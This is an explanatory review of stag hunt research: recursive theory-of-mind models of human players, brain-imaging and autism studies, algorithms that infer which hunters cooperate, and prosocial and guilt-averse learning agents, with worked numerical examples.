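High orders are also hard to tell apart. In the simulated hunt on the line, the value functions from order 4 upwards were nearly identical, because a hunter at order 4 already heads for the stag from almost everywhere. The researchers concluded that, for that game, they could say only that a player's cap was at least 5. The maze allows more varied routes, but an estimate of 5 instead of 4 or 7 still depends on small differences in the probabilities of certain steps.

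The researchers pooled the data and reported a single cap for the group. Pooling 240 rounds makes the statistical result look firmer, but only six people played them, and a model with one shared cap cannot show whether all six played alike. The winning model's high probability means that it described these moves better than the other fifteen models did. It is not the probability that people in general reason to that depth.

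Agents A and B had no beliefs about the volunteer, so volunteers would have gained nothing by considering what the computer expected of them. They had to recognise which of two partner types they had, and perhaps notice that agent A would join in once both hunters were near the stag, which takes one step of inference. Volunteers therefore could not benefit from the deeper steps that the model was designed to measure.

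Yoshida and colleagues call their model phenomenological, meaning that it describes people's choices without claiming that people carry out the calculations, consciously or otherwise. They also say that researchers have yet to test whether a person's level stays the same from one game to another. Earlier studies of single-round games had found two or three steps of reasoning, or an average of 1.5 to 2. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that single-round games give people less reason to plan around a partner, and they point out that the steps in those studies differ from the orders in theirs.

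Cooperation also may not require very deep reasoning about the other player. Devaine and colleagues simulated agents of levels 0 to 4, where level 0 is the learner that only tracks choices, and ran each of the 25 pairings 500 times. One of their games was the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to do the same thing but each prefers a different one. Two level-0 agents failed to coordinate, as did two level-1 agents, but sophistication above level 2 brought no further benefit. In a competitive game of hide and seek, by contrast, the more sophisticated player always had the advantage. When the researchers let more successful types spread through a population playing only the cooperative game, the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2. The battle of the sexes has no safe option like the rabbit, so the result may not carry over exactly to the stag hunt. Still, it suggests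 that a cooperative game is a poor place to look for evidence of very deep reasoning, because players gain so little from it.

### Brain activity and a partner that changes

Yoshida, Seymour and colleagues (2010) used the game again in a brain-imaging study, *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games*. People hunted with a computer partner that played at different levels of sophistication. According to *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging*, the players did not know that they were playing a computer, and its level changed from time to time. This is a harder test than the first experiment because a player could not work out the partner's level once and then stop paying attention.

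The researchers used their model to estimate, throughout the game, how uncertain each player should be about the partner's strategy and how deep the player's own strategy was, then looked for brain regions whose activity followed these estimates. Uncertainty was followed by activity in the rostral medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain's midline that is regularly active in studies where people think about other people's minds. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, further out to the side, followed the depth of the strategy.

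The first of these results supports the idea that players tracked their partner, though a learner that only counted the partner's choices would also be most uncertain just after the partner changed. The second is harder to interpret because activity that rises with the model's estimate of depth could come from planning the chase. Deep strategies in this game go after the stag, and trapping a moving stag from two sides takes more planning than walking up to a rabbit.

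### Autistic players and partners that respond

*Cooperation and heterogeneity of the autistic mind* (Yoshida, Dziobek and colleagues, 2010) tried to measure autistic adults' ability to plan separately from their ability to infer the partner's intentions. It fitted a model in which the two abilities can vary independently. The number of stags caught would not separate them, because someone who judges the partner correctly may still fail to see how the two of them could corner the stag.

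How well participants inferred their partner's sophistication predicted the severity of their autistic symptoms, while weaker planning was associated with a lower overall intellectual level. *New approaches to investigating social gestures in autism spectrum disorder* adds that the intelligence measures included both verbal and non-verbal tests, and that planning was not related to symptom severity. This pattern is some of the best support for the model, because symptom and intelligence scores come from outside the game. If the model's parameters for these two abilities only measured how often somebody caught the stag, they should not have correlated with different scores.

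Other evidence suggests that the difficulty does not extend to all strategic thinking. PsyPost reports on a study by Peter Pantelis and others in which 30 autistic adults and 51 other adults played the Beauty Contest, a game that people win by anticipating what the other players will choose. The two groups played similarly. This is consistent with the stag-hunt result, because players in the Beauty Contest don't have to interpret a partner's moves as they happen.

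The type of partner also seems to matter. In *Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents*, 104 students filled in a questionnaire about autistic traits and played a stag hunt against several computer agents. Students with higher trait scores cooperated less than the others when the agent simulated theory of mind, but more when it picked its prey at random at the start of each game and stuck to it. The paper's explanation is that high scorers found a fixed strategy easier to understand. The random agent's plan also did not depend on the student, who had to read its moves but did not have to make their own intentions clear. High scorers had trouble with both when the partner was responsive. The results may not apply to people with an autism diagnosis, because the study compared students by their level of autistic traits.

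People in general play differently when their partner can learn. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* compared a learning agent with four agents that followed set strategies: always hare, always stag, random choice, and repeating whatever had just worked. People took longer over their moves with the learning agent. In games where they ended up with nothing, they also took longer paths across the board, and the researchers suspected that they were trying to lead the agent towards the stag. If so, they were acting on a belief about what the partner would conclude from their moves. Such reasoning could never have helped a player paired with agent A or B. The longer paths could also come from confusion, since a partner that keeps changing is harder to predict.

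### Making the recursion computable

Modelling a partner who also learns takes a lot of computation. Even in the original experiment, the researchers had to calculate a value for every combination of the two hunters' and the stag's positions, and repeat this for every order. In a maze of 30 squares, that would be 27,000 combinations. The players in their model also treat the partner's order as fixed, although they keep changing their own. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that a player who allowed for the partner's learning would face an infinite regress again and need another cap to stop it.

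*A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* proposes a way to handle this with less computation. An agent spreads its belief over all levels instead of settling on the most probable one. It uses a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts that needs only one number, the average level λ. (This λ is unrelated to the noise in people's choices.) If λ is 1.5, an agent at level 3 expects its partner to be at level 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.28, 0.41 and 0.31, after leaving out the levels it cannot model.

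Updating the belief takes almost no work. The agent starts with two numbers, a and b, whose ratio a/b is its first estimate of λ. After m rounds, the new estimate is

(a + the sum of the levels observed) / (b + m).

With a = 3 and b = 2, the agent's estimate starts at 1.5. If the partner plays at level 3 for three rounds, the estimate rises to (3 + 9) / (2 + 3), or 2.4. To use the formula, the agent must be able to tell which level the partner played in each round. The sixty moves in the simulation on the line suggest that this may be the hardest part in a stag hunt.

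The framework then gives the agent two ways to choose its own moves. The first is to assume that the partner is exactly one level below. This fixes the partner's behaviour, so the game becomes an ordinary planning problem for a single agent, and a computer can solve one such problem for each level before the game starts. The second is to respond to the whole spread of possible levels. This is closer to the real situation, but planning around a partner whose level is hidden belongs to a class of problems that no algorithm can solve in general, so the framework uses an approximation called QMDP. For each possible level, the agent works out how good each move would be if it knew the partner was at that level. It then averages the results using its current beliefs, and has to solve the planning problems again each time those beliefs change.

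The paper presents the method without experiments. A drawback of the approximation in a stag hunt is that the agent would never step towards the stag just to find out whether its partner will follow. Averaging in this way amounts to assuming that all doubt about the partner will disappear after the next move, so the agent places no value on learning about its partner.

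## Observers judging which hunters are working together

Someone who watches a hunt without joining in can also try to infer what the hunters intend. With two hunters, the observer has to decide whether they are cooperating, and with three, who is cooperating with whom. All three may be after the same stag, any two may be after it while the third hunts alone, or each may be hunting alone, which makes five possible groupings. Four hunters can form 15 groupings, and five can form 52.

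In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm that infers which hunters are working together from a few moves, and compared its judgments with those of people who watched the same hunts. The algorithm uses inverse planning, which gives more probability to groupings that make the observed moves likely. The two-player maze study estimated recursion depth in much the same way.

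### Three operations for building a team

The algorithm assumes that hunters plan sensibly but leaves open whom they are planning with. An observer who assumed nothing about how hunters plan could not predict what they would do on an unfamiliar map. Shum and colleagues give several reasons not to assume that the hunters play a Nash equilibrium. Repeated games often have a huge number of equilibria and no clear way to choose among them. An equilibrium also can't explain a player who accepts a lower payoff to help somebody else, and there is plenty of evidence that people don't behave as equilibria predict.

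Its simplest hunters follow a base policy, which is the level 0 of earlier models. Three operations turn base policies into more elaborate plans.

Replacement removes a hunter from the game and substitutes a prediction of its moves. If A and B expect C always to walk left, for example, they can treat C as a moving obstacle, and the three-player game becomes a two-player game.

Best response finds the plan that earns a single hunter the most once replacement has removed the others. The value of making move a in state s is

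Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

T is the probability that the move leads to state s′, and the sum covers every state it might lead to. R is the immediate reward. The last term is the value of the best move available from s′. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Joint planning uses the same equation but treats the group as one player who controls every member and maximises their total reward. The action a becomes a combination of the members' moves, and R becomes the sum of their rewards. If each hunter can move in four directions or stay put, two hunters have 25 combinations of moves and three have 125. Each member then carries out its own part of the best combination.

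To model A hunting alone, the observer replaces B and C with their base policies and finds A's best response. To model A and B as a team, the observer replaces only C and plans jointly for the other two. To model all three as a team, the observer replaces no one. The observer can also apply one operation to the result of another, which produces what Shum and colleagues call Composable Team Hierarchies. Alternating replacement and best response produces "I think that you think" reasoning. Adding joint planning allows the observer to model alliances, such as B and C working together against A while A plans a response to both.

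Hunters in a stag hunt have little reason to form alliances against anyone, because they have no enemy to defeat. *Cooperate to compete* (Shum, 2018) had also studied this kind of model in Warlords, an Atari game in which players fight one another.

Joint planning avoids the regress of beliefs about beliefs that made the choice hard for Ann and Ben. If they ask what "we" should do, the answer is to hunt the stag, and neither has to guess what the other is guessing. But a self-interested hunter who is confident that the other will come makes much the same moves as a member of a team. The experiments included only structures with one layer of planning above the base policies. These cover hunters who plan with a partner and hunters who respond to a partner who follows simple habits, but not hunters who best-respond to a partner they expect to hunt stag. The algorithm can therefore identify two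 hunters who are pursuing a stag together, but not whether they think as a team or are each confident that the other will come.

### Scoring the structures

Bayes' rule gives each structure a probability in light of the moves so far:

P(structure | moves) ∝ P(structure) × P(first move | structure) × P(second move | structure) × …

The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The noisy choice rule gives the probability of each move, using the move's Q under that structure as its value. Shum and colleagues gave every structure the same prior probability.

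In an example with invented numbers, A stands at a fork, with a stag in one direction and a hare in the other, and the observer wants to know whether A is hunting with B or alone. A stag is worth 20 points to the team and a hare is worth 1 point to a lone hunter. A step towards the prize leaves two more moves to reach it, a step away leaves four, and γ is 0.9. For the team, stepping towards the stag is worth 20 × 0.9², or 16.2, and stepping towards the hare is worth 20 × 0.9⁴, or 13.1. For a lone hare hunter, stepping towards the hare is worth 0.81 and stepping towards the stag is worth 0.66. With β at 1, A steps towards the stag with probability 0.96 if it is in a team and 0.46 if it is alone.

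Suppose the observer initially considers a team and a lone hunter equally likely. A step towards the stag raises the probability of a team from 0.5 to 0.67, while a step towards the hare lowers it to 0.08. The step towards the hare is much stronger evidence because the choice rule depends on how many points are at stake. A lone hunter has so little to lose that it moves almost at random and could easily step towards the stag by chance, whereas a team member will hardly ever turn away from 20 points.

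To judge whether A and B are cooperating, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the structures in which they are on the same team. To predict A's next move, it averages the predictions of all the structures, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

### Thirty-seven people watch nine hunts

Shum and colleagues designed nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares. The hares did not move, the stags moved away from nearby hunters, and the hunters and stags all moved at the same time. A hunter caught a hare by walking onto its square and got 1 point. To catch a stag, at least two hunters had to enter its square at the same moment, and they split 20 points. The first catch ended the game.

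If two hunters catch the stag, each gets 10 points. As a single choice between stag and hare, the game has R = 10, T = P = 1 and S = 0, so the belief threshold is 1 / (9 + 1), or 0.1. With two possible partners who decide independently, the stag is the better choice if each is more than about 5 per cent likely to come, since one is enough. The threshold is higher when the game is played on a map, because the stag can escape and another hunter can end the game by taking a hare. Even so, a hare is the better choice only if the hunter strongly doubts that the others will come.

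The participants were 37 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They watched each scene unfold over three moves. After each move, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate whether each pair of hunters (A and B, B and C, and A and C) was cooperating. Three pairs, three moves and nine scenes gave 81 average ratings. In a second experiment with the same scenes, participants picked the move they expected each hunter to make next. This gave 53 judgments and 216 data points, each the share of people who picked a particular move.

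The table compares people's answers with those of three models. One averages over all the structures, another uses only the structure that best fits the moves, and the level-K model includes best response but not joint planning. The error is the root mean square difference between the model's answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Team ratings: correlation | Team ratings: error | Next moves: correlation | Next moves: error |
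|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over structures | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Best-fitting structure only | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Level-K | not compared | not compared | 0.38 | 0.41 |

A correlation of 0.90 means the averaging model accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation in the team ratings. For next moves, it accounts for about 55 per cent, against 14 per cent for the level-K model. People evidently expected hunters to coordinate in a way that a model of purely individual planning did not capture. The results are weaker evidence that people think in terms of teams, because the level-K model was the only alternative that did not include teams. A model of self-interested hunters who expect others to join them in hunting the stag would have been a tougher comparison.

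The figures also describe the average participant. Shum and colleagues found no systematic differences between individuals, but averaging removes a lot of noise, so the model would probably match any one person less closely. The 216 data points are not independent, because the shares for each judgment must add up to 1.

The model's judgments were more confident than those of the participants, whose ratings changed more slowly and stayed further from 0 and 1. In one scene, though, participants were quicker than the model to conclude that B and C were working together. Giving cooperative structures a higher prior brought the model closer to the participants' ratings in that scene. It is plausible that people may start out expecting cooperation, but the researchers reached this explanation after seeing the ratings, so it would need a test on new scenes.

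Averaging over structures improved the match for team ratings much more than for next moves. The researchers attributed this to the answer format, since people could express doubt with a slider but not by choosing a single move. Keeping only the best structure could also mislead a hunter, as in the maze model, because with a threshold of 0.1, even a 0.3 chance that B will cooperate justifies hunting stag.

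### A partner who turns back

In one scene, B and C seem about to corner a stag together. At the last moment, C goes for a hare instead, and no one catches a stag. People's judgments changed quickly when C turned away, and so did the algorithm's.

In the fork example, one move away from the stag outweighs two moves towards it. Before anyone moves, the probability that C is in a team is 0.5. C's first step towards the stag raises it to 0.67, and a second raises it to 0.81. When C then steps towards the hare, the probability drops to 0.26, below its starting value.

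People and the algorithm may have given low ratings at the end for different reasons. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities of all three moves under the same team structure, which treats the teams as fixed for the whole scene. When C turns back, the algorithm therefore gives a low probability that B and C were ever a team. A person might think that they were a team until C changed its mind. Either interpretation would lead to a low rating after the third move, so the ratings don't show which one people had. Shum and colleagues leave changes of allegiance to future work.

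The scene also doesn't show why C gave up a share of the stag for a single point. C might have expected the stag to escape, doubted that B would follow through, or never wanted the stag. An observer can rate the pair correctly without knowing which is true.

### Judging by analogy

The algorithm needs an explicit account of how teams plan, but the system in *Analogical Reasoning for Intent Recognition and Action Prediction in Multi-Agent Systems* (Rabkina and Forbus, 2019) does not. It compares a new hunt with hunts it has stored, finds the most similar one and applies the relationships from that hunt to the new one. Rabkina and Forbus had previously used this approach to model how children learn to reason about other people's knowledge and beliefs.

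The system describes each hunt in words rather than coordinates. It records who moved, who got closer to or further from whom, and which of these changes caused others. To judge a new hunt, it first makes a quick comparison to pick out up to three similar stored hunts, then compares their structure with the new hunt's in more detail. If hunters A and B in the new hunt correspond to two hunters who caught a stag together in a stored one, the system infers that A and B are cooperating.

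The researchers tested the system on each of the nine scenes in turn, with the other eight stored for reference. The stored hunts were complete and included labels, partly entered by hand, showing which hunters had cooperated. For the scene under test, the system was given only the moves made so far. Its accuracy was 77 per cent after the first move, 81 per cent after the second and 96 per cent after the third. It judged 27 pairs at each point, so these figures correspond to 21, 22 and 26 correct answers.

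Rabkina and Forbus counted two hunters as cooperating if they caught a stag together at the end. One pair did so in three of the scenes and all three hunters did so in two, so nine of the 27 pairs were cooperating. An observer who always answered "not cooperating" would be right 67 per cent of the time. The system's early score of 77 per cent amounts to only three more correct answers than that.

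To compare their system with people and with the algorithm of Shum and colleagues, the researchers counted any rating of at least 0.5 as a "yes". They estimated the ratings from published graphs, so ratings near 0.5 could have been misclassified. By this measure, people were the most accurate overall and were right about every pair after the third move. The analogical system matched people after the first move and was more accurate than the algorithm after the first and third. However, this measure scores predictions of the final catch, which the algorithm was not designed to make. Shum and colleagues instead tested how closely its graded ratings matched people's.

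Some of the "errors" may be good readings of the hunters' intentions. In the scene where C turns back, an observer could reasonably say after the second move that B and C are cooperating. This answer counts as wrong because B and C do not catch the stag.

### Judging each hunter alone

In *Approaching (super)human intent recognition in stag hunt with the Naïve Utility Calculus*, Miranda and Garibay (2022) claim to have the first model that can beat human observers after the first round of moves. The Naïve Utility Calculus assumes that people expect one another to choose the actions with the greatest utility, defined as reward minus cost. It is also a form of inverse planning, but for an individual, and uses Bayesian inference to estimate what rewards and costs would make that person's observed path worthwhile.

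*Humans in Algorithms, Algorithms in Humans* (Miranda, 2022) explains that the existing software could handle only one agent at a time, so the researchers made a separate map for each hunter and left out the other two. The software estimated which prey each hunter wanted. Hunters after the same stag would be working together, so cooperation could be inferred from these estimates. The software had no stored examples of hunts to learn from. It also had to infer from the hunters' paths that crossing a wall carried a large penalty, because it had no built-in rule that walls were impassable.

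After the first move, the model was at least eight percentage points more accurate than people and both earlier systems. After the second move, it did better than the analogical system but worse than people and the algorithm of Shum and colleagues. After the third, it did about as well as the analogical system, while people made no mistakes.

Eight percentage points is about two of the 27 pairs. The human score again came from a graph, with the group's average rating converted to a single yes or no. Nobody asked the participants to predict which hunters would catch a stag, so a cautious rating of 45 after one move would have counted as a "no". Miranda suggests that such caution might explain the result. The model's score is an average of 100 runs, but they all use the same nine scenes and differ only in the software's random sampling, so they don't show that the advantage would hold in other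 scenes.

The model was also poor at using extra evidence to predict moves. Miranda scored it on whether each hunter would move towards, move away from or stay level with the other hunters and prey. It was right 69 per cent of the time when it predicted the second move from the first, but only 49 per cent when it predicted the third from the first two. The analogical system scored 61 and 64 per cent on similar tests, where random guessing gives 33 per cent. When asked for the exact direction of the third move, the model was right 22 per cent of the time, barely better than the 20 per cent from guessing among five options. It did worst when a hunter moved in the same direction twice and then turned. It predicted only 8 per cent of those turns, even though some would have taken the hunter closer to the goal the model had inferred.

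A model that sees only one hunter at a time can therefore judge who will catch a stag together roughly as well as people can. This is a problem for using the nine scenes to test whether an observer understands relationships.

### Moving closer together

An observer could judge the scenes simply by counting two hunters as cooperating if they are approaching the same stag. Shum and colleagues varied the layouts and starting positions to make such shortcuts less likely to work, but did not test any. They acknowledge that their scenes always required teammates to come together in space.

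The later systems suggest that an observer could do well with a shortcut. The analogical system's descriptions consist largely of who moved closer to whom, and the Naïve Utility Calculus uses only individual paths. Neither result shows that people rely on such cues, and neither system was meant to reproduce people's graded ratings. Still, high accuracy in these scenes is not good evidence that an observer represents a team.

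The shortcut can also be wrong about intentions. Rabkina and Forbus describe two hunters who chase the same hare, find that they have surrounded a stag and decide to take it. They were rivals until the last move, but anyone judging by their positions would have thought they were teaming up. Two hunters might even catch a stag that happened to be on their way to the hare.

Shum and colleagues propose scenes with buttons that open doors, or hunters who can block one another. Suppose A has to stand on a button in one corner so that B can reach a stag in another. They would move apart to cooperate, so an observer who looked only for hunters coming together would wrongly judge that they weren't working together. An observer who worked out their joint plan would have reason to expect A to go to the button.

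### What the observer never has to decide

All these scores count every wrong answer equally, but some mistakes lose a hunter more points than others. In this game, a hunter who doubts a willing partner loses 9 points, getting 1 instead of 10, while a hunter who trusts an unwilling partner loses 1 point, getting 0 instead of 1.

The difference is large enough to reverse the ranking of two observers, so accuracy alone does not show how well an observer would hunt if it acted on its judgments. An observer who always says "not cooperating" is right about 67 per cent of pairs, and one who always says "cooperating" is right about 33 per cent. If each has to hunt with a single partner who will cooperate one time in three, the first always hunts hare and gets 1 point, while the second always hunts stag and averages 3.3. With the payoffs of the 5-4-3-0 game, where the threshold is 0.75, hunting hare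 would be the better policy.

People judged every pair correctly after the third move, but by then a hunter had made a catch and the game was over. B needed to know about C's change of plan before committing to the stag. A hunter who waits for conclusive evidence, as an observer safely can, may miss the catch.

Hunters also interpret each other's moves. If A steps towards the stag, B may become more willing to follow, and if A hesitates, B may give up. The people who rated the nine scenes could not affect what the hunters did, so they never had to make their own intentions clear or take a step to find out how somebody would respond. Shum and colleagues suggest giving this kind of inference to agents that choose their own moves, and other researchers have since done so.

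An agent that acts on its inferences may also need a different definition of cooperation from an observer's. Rabkina and Forbus point out that one hunter can intend to cooperate with another who has other plans, and that two hunters can try to catch a stag together and fail. Their system counts both cases as no cooperation. They think this is good enough for an observer but would cause an agent to miss chances to hunt stag. If B is heading for a stag and C is not going to help, they are not cooperating, but A could still join B.

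## Agents that cooperate because of their preferences, their beliefs or both

A hunter who always hunts the stag may have inferred that its partner will too, or it may value the partner's share of the prize so much that it hunts the stag without inferring anything. With a willing partner, both kinds of hunter catch the same number of stags, so the number caught is not enough to tell which kind a hunter is.

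### Different hunters with identical values

Yoshida and colleagues raise this problem about their own model of the maze hunt. In that model, two hunters who reason deeply about each other go for the stag, while two who reason shallowly usually go for the rabbit. But two shallow reasoners would behave exactly like two deep ones if each had the right extra payoffs.

The argument rearranges the equation for the value of a position. The value v is the payoff at that position, ℓ, plus the value the hunter expects after the next move. Let M₁ be the probabilities of reaching each next position if the partner plans deeply, and M₀ the same probabilities if the partner wanders with no goal. A deep hunter with a deep partner then has

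v = ℓ + vM₁.

Now take a shallow hunter, who assumes that the partner wanders. To arrive at the same values, it needs a different payoff, ℓ*, for which v = ℓ* + vM₀. Rearranging gives

ℓ* = v − vM₀ = ℓ + (vM₁ − vM₀).

Yoshida and colleagues call the term in brackets prosocial utility. It is the value a hunter expects after the next move with a deep partner, minus the value it expects with a wandering one.

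Suppose a hunter is waiting beside the stag, a position that earns no points in itself. The position after the next move is worth 12 points on average with a deep partner and 4 with a wandering partner. The deep hunter values waiting at 12. The shallow hunter values it at only 4, but an extra payoff of 8 for standing there raises this to 12. Hunters in this model choose moves by their values, so the two now move alike.

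Yoshida and colleagues describe the shallow hunter as altruistic, because positions that are good for its partner become attractive to it. It also values a payoff it can get alone less when the partner is doing badly, which they compare to guilt. "Altruistic" is a generous description, because the term in brackets contains only the hunter's own future value, and the partner's payoff matters only because it affects where the partner will go. The extra payoffs also have to come from somewhere, and calculating them requires first solving the game for two deep players. The researchers suggest that evolution could supply these payoffs by favouring groups whose members do well together. They think it more likely that birds evolved to find nurturing rewarding than that they reason about other minds.

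The two kinds of hunter behave alike only at equilibrium. Until then, a deep hunter adjusts to its partner, while an altruist's built-in payoffs keep it on the same strategy. If the partner switches to hunting rabbits, the deep hunter will too, but the altruist will keep waiting for the stag.

The volunteers in the maze adapted to their partners, which is evidence against fixed altruism. They could still have valued their partner's points, because volunteers who did so and also learned from experience would have changed strategy when the partner changed.

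The equivalence may also fail in competitive games. In a Stackelberg game, one firm decides how much to produce before its rival does. If the first firm understands how its rival will respond, it will produce a lot to make the rival cut back, whereas a firm that values its rival's profit will produce less.

### How caring lowers the belief threshold

Learners can also value a partner's payoff directly. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) ask whether a designer who wants a high payoff for its own agent should make that agent care about its partner's payoff. The designer controls only that agent, not the others it will meet. All the agents are still learning, and each treats the others as part of its environment.

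The analysis starts with a simple learning rule. Each player has a belief about how likely the partner is to hunt stag and chooses the best response to that belief. The player raises the belief after the partner hunts stag and lowers it after the partner hunts hare. If both players start above the belief threshold, both hunt stag, which raises both beliefs, so they keep hunting stag forever. If both start below it, they settle on hare in the same way. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

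A prosocial agent's reward is

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff.

A selfish agent has α = 0, and an agent with α = 0.5 gives both payoffs equal weight. In the 4-3-2-0 game, equal weighting produces these rewards:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4 | 1.5 |
| Agent hunts hare | 1.5 | 2 |

Hunting stag with a willing partner now gains the agent 2.5 instead of 1, because hunting hare would leave the partner with nothing. Hunting stag alone loses the agent 0.5 instead of 2, because the partner gets 3 from hunting hare alone. The threshold therefore falls from 2/3 to 0.5 / (2.5 + 0.5), or 1/6.

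For any α, the formula is

belief threshold = ((P − S) − α(T − S)) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The threshold reaches zero when α = (P − S) / (T − S), which is 2/3 in this game. An agent with at least that much concern for its partner hunts stag whatever it believes. If an agent that hunts hare gets the same payoff whatever its partner hunts (T = P), the threshold reaches zero only at α = 1, when the agent ignores its own payoff.

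A lower threshold enlarges the basin of attraction for stag. If each player's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the shares of starting points in the 4-3-2-0 game are as follows.

| | Both start above their thresholds, so stag | Both start below, so hare | One above and one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| One prosocial (α = 0.5) | 28% | 11% | 61% |
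| Both prosocial (α = 0.5) | 69% | 3% | 28% |

In the last column, the outcome depends on how quickly each player learns. Suppose Ann is prosocial with α = 0.5, Ben is selfish, and both start with a belief of 0.5. Each belief moves a tenth of the way towards 1 when the partner hunts stag and towards 0 when the partner hunts hare. At first, Ann hunts stag and Ben hunts hare. After four rounds, Ben's belief has risen to 0.67, just above his threshold, and Ann's has fallen to 0.33, still well above hers. From the fifth round on, both hunt stag. If Ann had been selfish too, both would have hunted hare in every round.

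Ann's concern for Ben eventually raises her own payoff. She gets 0 instead of 2 in each of the first four rounds, then 4 instead of 2 in every round after that, so she makes up the loss by the eighth round. But this works only because Ben learns. If he always hunted hare, Ann would wait alone for 11 rounds, losing 22 points, before her belief fell below 1/6 and she gave up. If α were 2/3 or more, she would never give up. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore advise playing selfishly with a partner who can't adapt enough to learn to hunt stag.

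Ann would pass the test that Yoshida and colleagues propose, since she changes strategy when her partner will not cooperate. But she does this using only a running estimate of how often Ben hunts stag. Her preference shows only in how slowly she responds to an uncooperative partner, and a selfish player who started out very trusting would respond slowly too.

### Learners without beliefs

The agents in Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments learn from rewards alone. In the two-player matrix game, each agent received a reward of 2 if both hunted stag and 1 for hunting hare, whatever its partner did. The researchers varied the reward for hunting stag alone. When it was lower, fewer pairs of selfish agents learned to hunt stag together. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither change guaranteed that the pair would cooperate.

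One prosocial agent has less influence in a larger group. The researchers put five agents on a network, where each agent made one choice and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents are linked only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial made the group much more likely to settle on stag. When all five were linked to one another, a single prosocial agent had little effect.

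The belief threshold helps to explain the difference. If an agent gets the average payoff from its games, it does better hunting stag when the share of its neighbours doing so is above the threshold. With a payoff of −1 for hunting stag alone, the threshold is 2/3. An outer agent's only neighbour is the central agent, so if the central agent hunts stag, the share is 100 per cent. In the fully connected network, each agent has four neighbours, so one stag hunter among them makes the share only 25 per cent.

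Prosocial rewards helped even less in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiple of the lowest effort minus their own effort. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high. If the multiple is 2, a player who raises their effort from 0 to 1 gains on average only if there is at least an even chance that all four others do the same, so each of the others must be about 84 per cent likely to do so. Caring about the others helps little, because an agent's extra effort benefits nobody if another player makes no effort.

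Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of neural networks on four games in which the choice between safe and risky play takes many moves:

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, two agents on a five-by-five grid collect plants for 1 point each or meet at the stag for 5 each. An agent that meets the stag alone loses points, and the stag moves towards whichever agent is closer.
- In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2.
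- In Escalation, the agents earn 1 point each whenever they step onto a marked square together. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak's length.
- Escalation Pong applies the same idea to an Atari game. Each hit earns both players a point, and dropping the ball penalises the other player.

Prosocial rewards generally helped pairs to coordinate, and higher penalties made coordination less likely. Escalation illustrates why the rewards make such a difference when penalties are high. Suppose the agents look only one step ahead, the penalty equals the length of the streak, and neither is penalised if both stop at once. With a streak of 9, a selfish agent should continue if it is more than 90 per cent sure that its partner will continue. An agent with α = 0.5 needs to be only 45 per cent sure, and never needs to be more than 50 per cent sure, however long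 the streak gets.

One prosocial agent was enough to help in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov Stag Hunt. Agents that move at random in Harvest often pick mature plants by accident, and if one agent waits, the other can easily learn to wait too. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the agent the stag is chasing is likely to run into it while the other agent is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. When the researchers tried a stag that ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it, because two agents exploring at random rarely reach it together.

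A trained agent's choice of prey depends on chance events early in training as well as on its preferences, so an agent that avoids the stag may still give considerable weight to its partner's payoff.

Prosocial rewards also have drawbacks outside the stag hunt. A partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a prisoner's dilemma. When an agent has little influence on other players' payoffs, including those payoffs in its reward mostly adds noise, which can slow learning. The researchers used only α = 0 and α = 0.5 in their experiments, partly because an agent with α close to 1 can learn behaviour that is bad for both itself and the pair.

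### Guilt about what the partner expected

An agent that feels guilty about disappointing its partner needs some idea of what its partner expected. The agents in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* therefore have two beliefs. If Ann is such an agent, her zero-order belief is the probability she assigns to Ben cooperating. Her first-order belief is her estimate of the probability Ben assigns to her cooperating.

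Ann predicts that Ben will choose the option with the higher expected payoff for him if her first-order belief about him is correct. In the 4-3-2-0 game, she predicts stag if she thinks he puts the probability of her choosing stag above 2/3. She then moves her zero-order belief towards this prediction, and moves it further if her earlier predictions have been accurate. She also moves her first-order belief towards the choice she has just made, because she assumes that Ben has noticed it.

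From the two beliefs, Ann calculates the payoff that Ben expects. If he gets less than that, she loses reward in proportion:

guilt = θ × (Ben's expected payoff − Ben's actual payoff).

There is no guilt if Ben gets at least what he expected. The number θ (theta) is Ann's sensitivity to guilt.

Suppose Ann puts both probabilities at 0.8. Ben's expected payoff is then 0.64 × 4 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.04 × 2, or 3.12. If θ is 1 and Ann hunts hare while Ben hunts stag, her reward drops from 3 to −0.12. If both hunt hare, it drops from 2 to 0.88, because Ben expected more than 2. If both hunt stag, it stays at 4. With these rewards, Ann does better hunting stag if she thinks the probability that Ben will hunt stag is above about 0.2, instead of 2/3. If θ is above 2, she does better hunting stag whatever Ben does.

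But if both probabilities are 0.2, Ben's expected payoff is only 1.92. He gets 2 when they both hunt hare, so Ann feels no guilt, whatever the value of θ. Hunting hare together therefore remains an equilibrium for guilt-averse agents who expect little of each other. Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents differ in that their concern for their partners does not depend on anybody's expectations.

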